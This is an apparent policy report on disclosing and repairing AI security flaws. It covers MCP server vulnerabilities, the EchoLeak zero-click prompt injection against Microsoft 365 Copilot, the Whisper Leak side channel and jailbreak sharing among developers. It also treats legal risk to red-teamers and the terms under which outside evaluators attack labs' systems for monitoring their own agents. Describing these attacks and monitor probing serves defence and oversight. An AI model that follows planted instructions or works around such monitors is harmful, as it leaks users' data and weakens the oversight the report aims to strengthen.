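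On 27 October AWS (2026), one of the affected vendors, confirmed a flaw in its AWS API MCP Server, which lets assistants operate a customer's cloud account. The flaw affected versions from 1.3.0 up to but not including 1.6.0, and AWS told users to upgrade. In an earlier bulletin about a different flaw in the same server, AWS (2026) had told users to install version 1.3.9 and to patch any modified copies themselves. The October flaw also affected 1.3.9, so customers who installed that version would have needed to upgrade again. AWS can repair its own code, but each customer has to install the repair.

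It can also be hard to tell who maintains the flawed code. ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* describes a flaw in aws-mcp-server, a volunteer project that Amazon doesn't maintain. The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 3 September 2025 and published an advisory after the maintainer rejected the report on 15 December. A less experienced finder might well have reported it to Amazon, whose official servers did not have the flaw.

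### Whether MCP itself was at fault

Hen mainly blamed implementations, but OX Security blamed the design of MCP in its April 2026 report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. MCP can connect an assistant to a tool by starting the tool as a program on the same computer. OX Security found applications that let outsiders influence which program started, so an attacker could take over the computer. It estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable and asked Anthropic to change the official software kits, for example by allowing them to start only commands on an approved list.

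Anthropic declined and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also reported. According to OX Security, Anthropic considered the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what their applications passed to it. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record, so the fuller explanation comes from OX Security, its critic. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

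The position that OX Security attributes to Anthropic is reasonable up to a point. Software built to start programs has to start the ones it is told to, and a developer whose application lets a stranger choose the program has made a serious mistake. A list of approved programs might also break tools that work safely now. But when many developers make the same mistake, the default is probably encouraging it. Only three of the ten affected products that OX Security listed had patches when it published. Anthropic could have added a prominent warning to the kits, or a safer setting that developers could turn off, with little effort.

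OX Security, which sells products that detect this problem, exaggerates when it claims that a change to the protocol would have protected millions of users "instantly". Developers would first have had to adopt the new kit, and their customers would then have had to install the new version, as AWS's customers did. But a safer kit would protect future applications, which patches to existing products cannot do.

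OX Security blamed Anthropic about four months after Anthropic had given MCP to the foundation. If one organisation owns a protocol and another controls it day to day, a finder needs to know which can approve a change. The foundation could help by naming one address for reports about the protocol and publishing its reasons when it decides a reported behaviour is intended.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft had no such dispute over EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. A specially written email could make Copilot leak a company's internal information, even if nobody clicked on the email. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft ran the service and could repair it on its own servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public vulnerability record, lists Microsoft as the vendor.

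The repair was still slow. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Even if Aim reported the flaw on the last day of January, publication came 131 days later, compared with the 90 days that Project Zero allowed. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that the details stayed private until Microsoft had fixed all the risks, and that Microsoft said no customers were affected.

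EchoLeak shows that a company with full control can still take months to fix a flaw, so a long delay doesn't prove that companies were passing a report to one another. But it was clear which company was responsible when Aim's co-founder told the press that the repair time was on the "very high side". If an MCP server is still vulnerable after a private report, an outsider can't easily tell whether its maker is ignoring the report, is waiting for a change to a shared kit, or has released a fix that customers haven't installed.

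Microsoft's fix also covered only its own product. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Flaws that transfer between competing models

Competitors that share a flaw may have no contract with each other and no reason to talk. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes an example from before ChatGPT. He and his colleagues at Cambridge found that invisible or misleading characters could fool systems that translate text or detect abusive posts. They told the companies whose models they had broken and proposed defences. More than two years later, almost nothing had changed, except that Google seemed to have made Google Translate resist invisible characters and look-alike letters, though not characters that change the direction of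 text.

The same team used similar techniques to make computer code look harmless to a human reviewer while doing something else when it ran. Dozens of programming tools received patches after a 99-day coordinated disclosure. The finders and the basic trick were the same in both cases, so neither explains why the language systems went unfixed. Boucher suggests the reasons may include the cost of retraining large models, less press coverage, and data scientists who were not used to shipping urgent patches. He also thinks security staff and language-model staff, even at one company, may each expect the other to fix such a problem.

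Makers of programming tools also disagreed about whose problem it was. Oracle, which maintains the Java language, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because it doesn't supply tools for reviewing code. The team behind the Rust language added a warning. Publication can also reach companies that a finder doesn't know are affected and so can't warn privately. The maintainers of the Julia language had not received the private report but released a fix anyway, which Boucher counts as a benefit of publication.

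Reporting a shared flaw takes a lot of work. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post about the same disclosures, describes how some vendors wanted a web form and others a bounty platform, an email or a message to an encrypted mailing list. A form like FLARE-AI would reduce the typing, but bounties are a harder problem. They typically restrict whom a finder may tell during a repair, and as far as Boucher knew, no major company paid one for a report that came through CERT/CC. A finder who wants to be paid will therefore send separate, confidential reports to the companies with bounties, and the others may hear nothing until publication. Boucher recommends that bounties also pay for reports through a shared channel. This seems right, since a company loses nothing if its competitors repair the same flaw at the same time, and it may use their software.

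In practice, the finder usually has to notify every affected company. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a team that worked with all the companies it knew were affected before publishing. The team also sent advance copies to others that might be affected, even where it couldn't confirm the flaw. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) covers a flaw that makes many models overlook small errors in familiar-looking code. The finders told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies in August 2025, but were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper.

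In the largest of these efforts, researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 that someone watching the network could infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data sent (*Whisper Leak*, 2025). By November, they could name four providers that had fixed the flaw, including OpenAI and Microsoft, while others had declined or never answered. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had already adopted a defence after earlier research on a similar flaw. That defence was public, but OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a similar one only when the new reports prompted them to.

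### Sharing between developers

Developers have set up one arrangement for telling each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement, which dates from March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information it covers:

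- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security, including to find and repair the same flaw in its own systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) claims that the sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of flaws that members shared or repaired. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online forum comment, notes that the full agreement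 isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it.

The agreement probably works best for a universal jailbreak that one member learns about and the other five could reproduce. It is much less useful for a flaw like the one in *Whisper Leak*, which also affected models from xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, none of which are members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. But Deskwise, Linkport and Brindle would still not be told about a jailbreak of Orrin's model, even though it might affect all their customers.

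The Forum also argues that sharing information about a flaw should not automatically trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, since companies would then share less. This is a fair point about flaws that haven't hurt anyone, but it means that six competitors could know about a serious weakness while governments and the public did not. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would avoid this by notifying governments too.

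### Open-weight models

A developer can't repair other people's copies of an open-weight model. It can release a better version and announce the flaw, but it may not know who has the old one. Whoever runs a copy then has to decide whether to replace it, add a filter or do nothing.

The host must fix some flaws, whoever made the model. *Whisper Leak* tested DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model on DeepSeek's own service and on Microsoft's. The attack scored 99.4% against DeepSeek's service and 99.9% against Microsoft's, where 100% means it identified the sensitive topic perfectly. The leak came from the way each host sent answers to users, so a fix by DeepSeek would not have protected Microsoft's customers, and Microsoft could fix its own service without retraining the model.

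Websites that distribute models can also act. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined model files that could run hostile code on the computer of anyone who opened them. The researchers notified Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, so that it could explain the risk better, and contacted companies that had published models there. A site can label or remove a dangerous file and warn people who try to download it, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

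Releasing a safer version of an open-weight model does not prevent the jailbreaks that matter most. A hospital that runs the model will probably install the safer version if someone tells it about the release, but a person who wants weapons instructions will keep the old version because it is unsafe, and no host controls that person's access. Only the developer could have acted on such flaws, and only before it published the weights.

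### Origin, control and the cost of repair

One way to assign responsibility is by *origin*, so that whoever created the flaw has to repair it. This seems fair and gives companies a reason to design carefully. It works badly when a flaw has several origins. The leak of the Brindle customer's address, for example, depended on a model that followed planted instructions, a connector that released the order and an agent that could send messages to strangers. Assigning responsibility by origin also fails for open-weight models, because their developers can't repair copies that others have downloaded.

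Another rule assigns responsibility by *control*, so whoever runs the system must make it safe. The operator can act fastest, as Brindle could by switching off its agent. But there are many operators, and they often lack the staff to follow every warning. Hen told Newsweek that businesses receive so many reports of vulnerabilities that "they can't fix it all". If operators repaired 90% of the 200,000 vulnerable installations that OX Security reported, 20,000 would still be open to attack.

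Warning operators one at a time may not help much either. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) measured security flaws at 129 organisations, and its researchers sent private reports covering 40 of them in March 2026. Eight months later, about half of the serious flaws were gone, at the same rate whether or not the organisation had received a report. These were ordinary flaws in websites, email and servers. Each report was a single email, so a phone call or a public deadline might have worked better.

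The remaining rule gives the duty to whoever can repair the flaw most cheaply, whom legal scholars call the "cheapest cost avoider". It usually favours repairs to shared components, because one change can save thousands of operators from making their own. Boucher likewise thought the most robust place to stop his code attack was the specification of each programming language, which every compliant tool has to follow. He expected changes to shared standards to take years, so he also wanted tools further down the chain to add defences in the meantime. But companies disagree about costs. Anthropic could say that each application builder can cheaply check its own inputs, while OX Security could say that Anthropic can cheaply make those checks unnecessary, and each knows its own costs better than the other's.

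For the first few days, whoever runs the system should probably be responsible for limiting the damage, starting immediately, even if the flaw came from a supplier. After that, the lasting repair should probably fall to the party that can protect the most users with the least effort. That would be Deskwise for the agent's permissions and the maintainers of MCP for an unsafe default in the official kits. The flaw's origin is more useful for deciding who pays, and who must act when the parties can't agree on costs. For open-weight models, origin has to come first, because the developer loses control of the model once the weights are public.

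A shared flaw may go unfixed if the report stops at the first company that turns it away. That company may be right that someone else should fix the flaw. But because it usually knows its suppliers and customers better than the finder does, it should have to tell the finder which party it thinks should act and why, and pass the report to that party if the finder agrees.

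## Whether legal risk stops researchers from reporting

A researcher who tests a product uninvited may have to break its terms of service to find a flaw. If she reports the flaw, the company learns who broke the terms and how, whereas an attacker can avoid this exposure by keeping quiet. If she is too afraid to report it, the company can't act on her finding.

### What an uninvited researcher risks

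The most likely penalty for a researcher is a closed account. AI companies' terms commonly forbid users from bypassing safety measures, and a company can enforce those terms without going to court. It could also sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show that a jailbreak reported to it had caused much loss.

Two US laws carry heavier penalties. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets the victim sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Researchers feared that a model's safeguards might count as such a measure, which would make a jailbreak illegal.

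| Risk | Who can act | Known use against good-faith AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed account | The company | Yes, at Midjourney and Baidu |
| Suit for breach of contract | The company | Only general threats |
| CFAA | Federal prosecutors or the company | Apparently none |
| DMCA, section 1201 | Federal prosecutors or the company | Apparently none |
| Possessing sexual images of children | Prosecutors | Apparently none |

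A private threat from a company's lawyers would leave no public trace, so the last four rows may understate the problem.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses two cases in which AI companies banned or suspended accounts. In the first, the artist Reid Southen was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work. After he first reported his results, Midjourney banned him more than once and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten "legal action or a permanent ban" against users who try to infringe intellectual property. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. In the second case, a team studying jailbreaks left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main tests, partly because Ernie was built for Chinese and partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts.

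Sexual images of children are a separate problem because the evidence itself is illegal. Knowingly possessing them is a federal crime in the United States, even for someone with good intentions. The law offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but it does not cover making or sending them. A red-teamer who tested an image generator thoroughly would also soon have too many images to qualify.

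A researcher who comes across such an image should therefore stop testing, and should not copy it or attach it to a report. She can write down the product, the version and the time, and contact the authorities or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives these reports in the United States. The FLARE-AI form rightly stops its ordinary process at this point. Because researchers have to stop testing, outsiders can test whether a model sexualises pictures of consenting adults, but they can hardly measure how often it produces these illegal images and have to guess.

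### The 2024 copyright decision

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from section 1201, on the advice of the Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another exemption to cover research into bias in generative AI. The bounty platform HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked for it to cover other harmful outputs too, because the security exemption might not protect someone testing for discrimination.

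The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, agreed that the research was valuable and that it probably didn't infringe anyone's copyright. She nevertheless recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Her reason was that section 1201 wasn't what stood in the researchers' way. She took the three barriers they had described in turn:

- Account requirements. A password system does control access to a work. But most district courts that have considered the question have held that logging in with valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user has no permission to be there. Opening a new account after a ban therefore doesn't break section 1201, whereas hacking the login system might.
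- Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send. These ask users to refrain from doing something, so they don't control access in the sense the law requires. Researchers who slow down their requests are complying with the limit.
- Safeguards against harmful answers. Countless ordinary prompts pass through them, so they don't lock anything away. The system also appears to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

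The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Copyright Office's reasoning "actually good news", since researchers learned that common methods don't by themselves violate section 1201. That is fair, and the reasoning probably helps red-teamers more than a narrow exemption would have. But it isn't a court ruling, and the Register described parts of the record as thin and added that she was not approving of researchers who break a platform's terms. An exemption would have protected researchers more firmly. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, supported one.

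In the current round of exemption rulemaking, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed on 28 October 2026 to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should last until October 2030 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). Comments on the ten proposed classes are open until 22 March 2027. Petitions for new exemptions closed on 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed that deadline and wants a new exemption for AI research will have to wait for the next round.

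### Computer-crime law and the 2022 policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the more serious worry because it depends on permission, which a company can withdraw. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may use a computer system doesn't break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This helps a researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account, but the Court left open whether only technical barriers, or also written policies, can put part of a system off limits.

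Someone who returns after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. Southen's actions may therefore be safe under section 1201 but risky under the CFAA. The researcher in the invented Larkmail case would face much less risk because she used only her own test accounts and had received no warning.

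In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. HackerOne has since asked the department how this policy applies to AI. The company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). A prompt injection that steals invoices is plainly a security matter, but a test of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women may not be. However, such a test is also much harder to describe as breaking into a computer.

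The Justice Department's policy guides federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right they could enforce in court, and a later administration can change it. It also doesn't stop states from prosecuting researchers under their own computer-crime laws or companies from suing them. But the department seems sympathetic to AI research. In 2024 its computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of studying whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy.

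### What a company can promise

Companies can remove some of the legal risk by offering researchers a safe harbor. In a study of 264 AI vendors, Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. That is roughly 54 policies, so about four in five of the vendors offered no safe harbor. Even a safe harbor in a policy that mentions AI may not cover jailbreaks, because many of these policies exclude them.

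HackerOne (2026) launched a standard promise for AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. According to HackerOne's customer help page, *Safe Harbor*, the promise covers tests of unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and a company can't withdraw it retroactively because of a later disagreement. HackerOne sells AI red-teaming, so it benefits from more of this research, but the promise does fill a gap left by the security version.

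Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas new programmes on the platform get its older safe harbor for security research by default. Adopting the AI version doesn't change the scope of a bounty, so a company could promise not to sue someone for a jailbreak and still decline to pay for it or fix it.

A company that promises not to sue researchers gives up only its own claims, so a prosecutor can still bring a case even if the company objects. The promise still helps, because a CFAA case depends on whether the researcher had authorisation, and it is hard to prove they lacked it when the owner had published it. GitHub, for example, declares that research within its policy is "authorized" under the CFAA, and it waives DMCA claims for bypassing the protections on the applications in its bounty. But no company policy can authorise anyone to possess sexual images of children.

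A company also cannot give permission on behalf of others. Larkmail could authorise tests of its email assistant, but not of Orrin's model or a stranger's inbox. The HackerOne promise likewise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Adopters agree to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research, but that support could range from writing a letter to paying a lawyer's fees, and the third party can still sue. Hacktron's researchers crossed this kind of boundary between companies when they reached OpenAI through Discourse's forum software.

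The EU Code of Practice's promise not to retaliate goes further in one respect, because it covers technical as well as legal retaliation, which should rule out closing an evaluator's account. But the promise is part of a measure under which signatories give independent evaluators free access to their models, so it may well not cover an uninvited researcher with an ordinary account.

### Whether a safe harbor would shelter misuse

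Developers have a reasonable objection to promising researchers too much protection. Suppose a company catches a user extracting instructions for a weapon, and he says he was red-teaming. The company can't tell from its records whether this is true, because the questions and answers would be the same either way. If a broad safe harbor stopped the company from closing his account until it could prove bad faith, he could keep extracting instructions in the meantime.

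Opponents of the copyright exemption made a related complaint about its scope in 2024. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, argued that the exemption's supporters hadn't clearly defined the research, and a lawyer for a group of copyright owners said the wording covered "any computer under the sun". These groups were mainly worried about software markets and film piracy, but a developer could raise the same objection to making a vague promise.

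Supporters of safe harbors reply that researchers must meet conditions to count as acting in good faith. HackerOne's definition for security research requires people to test solely to find or correct a flaw, to avoid harming anyone, and to use what they learn mainly to make the kind of system they tested safer. It excludes extortion. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the steps needed to show that a vulnerability probably exists, and forbids stealing or deleting data. Under the EU code, evaluators lose their protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data or use their findings as a threat.

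These conditions work well for ordinary security flaws. A researcher who can read one invoice has proved the flaw and doesn't need to download a thousand. The conditions are harder to apply to a universal jailbreak, because a researcher can show that it is universal only by getting many forbidden answers. Some academics already limit the danger by publishing a few shortened examples, and Barton-Cooper redacted his evidence before sending it to xAI. A developer could go further and publish harmless test questions that its model refuses, so that researchers could prove the jailbreak works without collecting anything dangerous.

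It also matters who judges good faith. IBM (2025) requires research to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM", and a company might decide that an embarrassing publication had harmed it. HackerOne's guidance is better because it advises that the company shouldn't decide alone, and that the two sides should look to best practice if they disagree. But it names no one to resolve the disagreement, and best practice for testing AI is still unsettled. For serious disputes, an outside panel would be fairer, like the one Cattell and colleagues propose for deciding what counts as a flaw.

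### How strong the evidence of deterrence is

Many people who study AI flaws believe that legal risk discourages research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accuse AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, claims that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says some researchers without connections to leading laboratories fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chance of a job at those companies.

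These accounts are informed, but they contain few details and come from people who were campaigning for a safe harbor. The Copyright Office found little when it looked for specifics. A paper by several of the exemption's supporters contained no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. Southen finished his project. The team that largely avoided Baidu's chatbot tested models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble. But the Office was considering only whether section 1201 was to blame, so its finding doesn't show that account bans are harmless. It accepted both cases as some evidence that account controls hamper research.

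The same supporters noted that independent testing concentrates on Meta's open models, which researchers can run on their own computers without risking an account. This may be indirect evidence that researchers fear bans, but open models are also cheaper to test at scale and allow experiments that closed services don't. Rehberger, by contrast, openly named many companies in his month of reports, but he is an established researcher with a public reputation. A student whose thesis depends on one account might behave differently.

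Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether people test, and much less of it concerns whether they report what they find. The Midjourney case is the most relevant, because the bans began after Southen made his results known. A researcher who heard about it might reasonably test without telling anyone, or report anonymously, which few reporting systems allow. Unsent reports are hard to count, but a survey could ask researchers which findings they had withheld and why, and HackerOne could compare the number of AI reports a company receives before and after it adopts the new safe harbor.

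It is reasonable to believe that fear of losing an account deters some researchers and that fear of prosecution deters fewer, though neither effect can yet be quantified. Most safe harbors focus on lawsuits, which are less common than account loss. Developers could do more by promising not to close an account because of a good-faith report and by letting suspended researchers appeal to a person. They could still suspend someone who seemed dangerous while they investigated, so the burden on them would be small even if some people falsely claimed to be researchers.

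## What outside evaluators working under contract can get fixed or published

An evaluator working under contract doesn't need a safe harbor, because the developer has asked her to attack its system. She can also see things customers can't. In return, the contract usually limits what she may say about them.

### The bargain

In 2025 OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test its safeguards against biological misuse. It gave the institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), these steps helped the institute find failures that would have been much harder for outsiders to identify.

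Evaluators often give up control over publication in exchange for access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received similar access under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Lawyers can reasonably check a post for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff, who manage the company's reputation, should approve a safety finding.

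Even an honest check for trade secrets causes disputes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a company may want to hide how its monitoring system chooses which actions to inspect, but a reader can't judge the system without knowing roughly how it does this.

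A contract can give an evaluator any of four rights. The right to *test* determines which systems, records and staff she can access. The right to *publish* determines whether she needs the company's consent to release her findings. The right to *resist redaction* lets her object when the company removes a passage, or at least tell readers that something important is missing. The right to *check the repair* lets her attack the system again after the company has tried to fix it. A company that grants only the right to test gets expert advice on its flaws but can ignore that advice.

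### The pilot review of OpenAI

In a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers were never alone on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities.

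OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. METR and Redwood accepted these terms and expect more openness in future. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, which relays a CNBC report, they said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

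OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The statement doesn't cover any flaws that OpenAI considered irrelevant to those safeguards. A retest would also have been useful because OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise, and the evaluators had assessed the version in place on or before 21 July.

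The lack of published detail probably did OpenAI's customers little direct harm, since they had no patch to install or setting to change. The missing retest is more serious because nobody can test OpenAI's internal monitoring without the company's permission. Unless OpenAI invites someone back, the public has to rely on what the company says. In the hypothetical Larkmail case, by contrast, anyone with the mobile app could have discovered that it was still exposed.

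METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and METR gave the company a private 26-page report. METR (2026) announced in March that "some" of the flaws had since been patched, which implied that others remained. In May, METR said it had published more detailed findings. This suggests that a private report can lead to publication if the contract allows it.

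### What redactions can hide

METR puts a short statement at the top of a report to tell readers whether the company's redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, has a similar statement.

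Readers learn whether the withheld information would have changed the evaluators' conclusion, without learning the information itself. Telling them this does the company almost no harm unless it wanted to hide something important, so there is little excuse for a contract that forbids it.

Such a statement can't cover evidence the evaluator never saw. A company could avoid an awkward finding by leaving the relevant evidence out of the agreed scope, and it would then have nothing to redact. In its proposal of 14 October, METR therefore asked developers to let evaluators be open about limits on their access as well as about redactions. It also asked for private interviews with staff and timely publication.

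There is some evidence that evaluators with privileged access will still publish unwelcome conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models, partly for its small sample. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had read five passages missing from the public version, seen a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider could have criticised the survey, but could not have known whether the missing passages answered the criticism.

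### Embedded evaluators since September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By late November, Anthropic had come much closer to keeping its promise, at least with one evaluator.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted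 significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic does not offer these terms to every evaluator. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier for its ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR published reviews of two other sections of the same report on 20 October and 5 November. Readers of an externally reviewed report therefore need to know each reviewer's tier to tell how much access it had and whether it needed approval to publish.

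OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces many of the terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on agreement about its scope. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

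| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, pilot | Three weeks, with internal code and some staff | Broad summary only | OpenAI may redact, and evaluators can't independently disclose what it removed |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams | No veto by Anthropic | Narrow, and METR may question it publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval | Covered by the approval |
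| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports | Only for confidentiality, and Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | Nothing public about models used only internally | Not specified in the published summary |

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it makes employees, an evaluator's best source, less useful if the company doesn't want to cooperate. Transluce's terms are stricter. Its disclosure policy allows confidentiality agreements to override it, and one apparently does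 in this case.

Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the research teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection is sound. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi agrees, but calls the four assessors credible and their work valuable. He points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

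Short visits with selected staff and a narrow scope do not amount to employee-level access. OpenAI could reasonably call this a first phase, and it presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Anthropic's arrangement also depends on which evaluator the company chooses and whether it remains willing to cooperate, since no law requires Anthropic to renew it after a harsh review.

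Embedding evaluators inside a company could make repairs easier to check. METR's staff at Anthropic could retest a flaw a month after reporting it without negotiating another visit, as long as their access covers the affected system. A team whose four months of access have ended would have to negotiate access again to check a repair that took the company five months.

### The repair of ChatGPT Agent

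Supporters of private testing often cite OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for a user. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found two new security vulnerabilities in it. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then found that they could form part of an attack that worked about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

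That figure comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the companies with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to their blog posts for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. Neither institute gives a repair time or states that it tested this repair. Both would probably have objected to a false account of their work, so the claim is believable, but only OpenAI attests to it.

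The speed of the repair is also poor evidence of how quickly flaws in models get fixed. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent, and OpenAI could stop it by fixing any one part it depended on. OpenAI fixed its side of the Hacktron break-in about as quickly, though those researchers had no privileged access, so a fast repair of this kind doesn't seem to require a contract.

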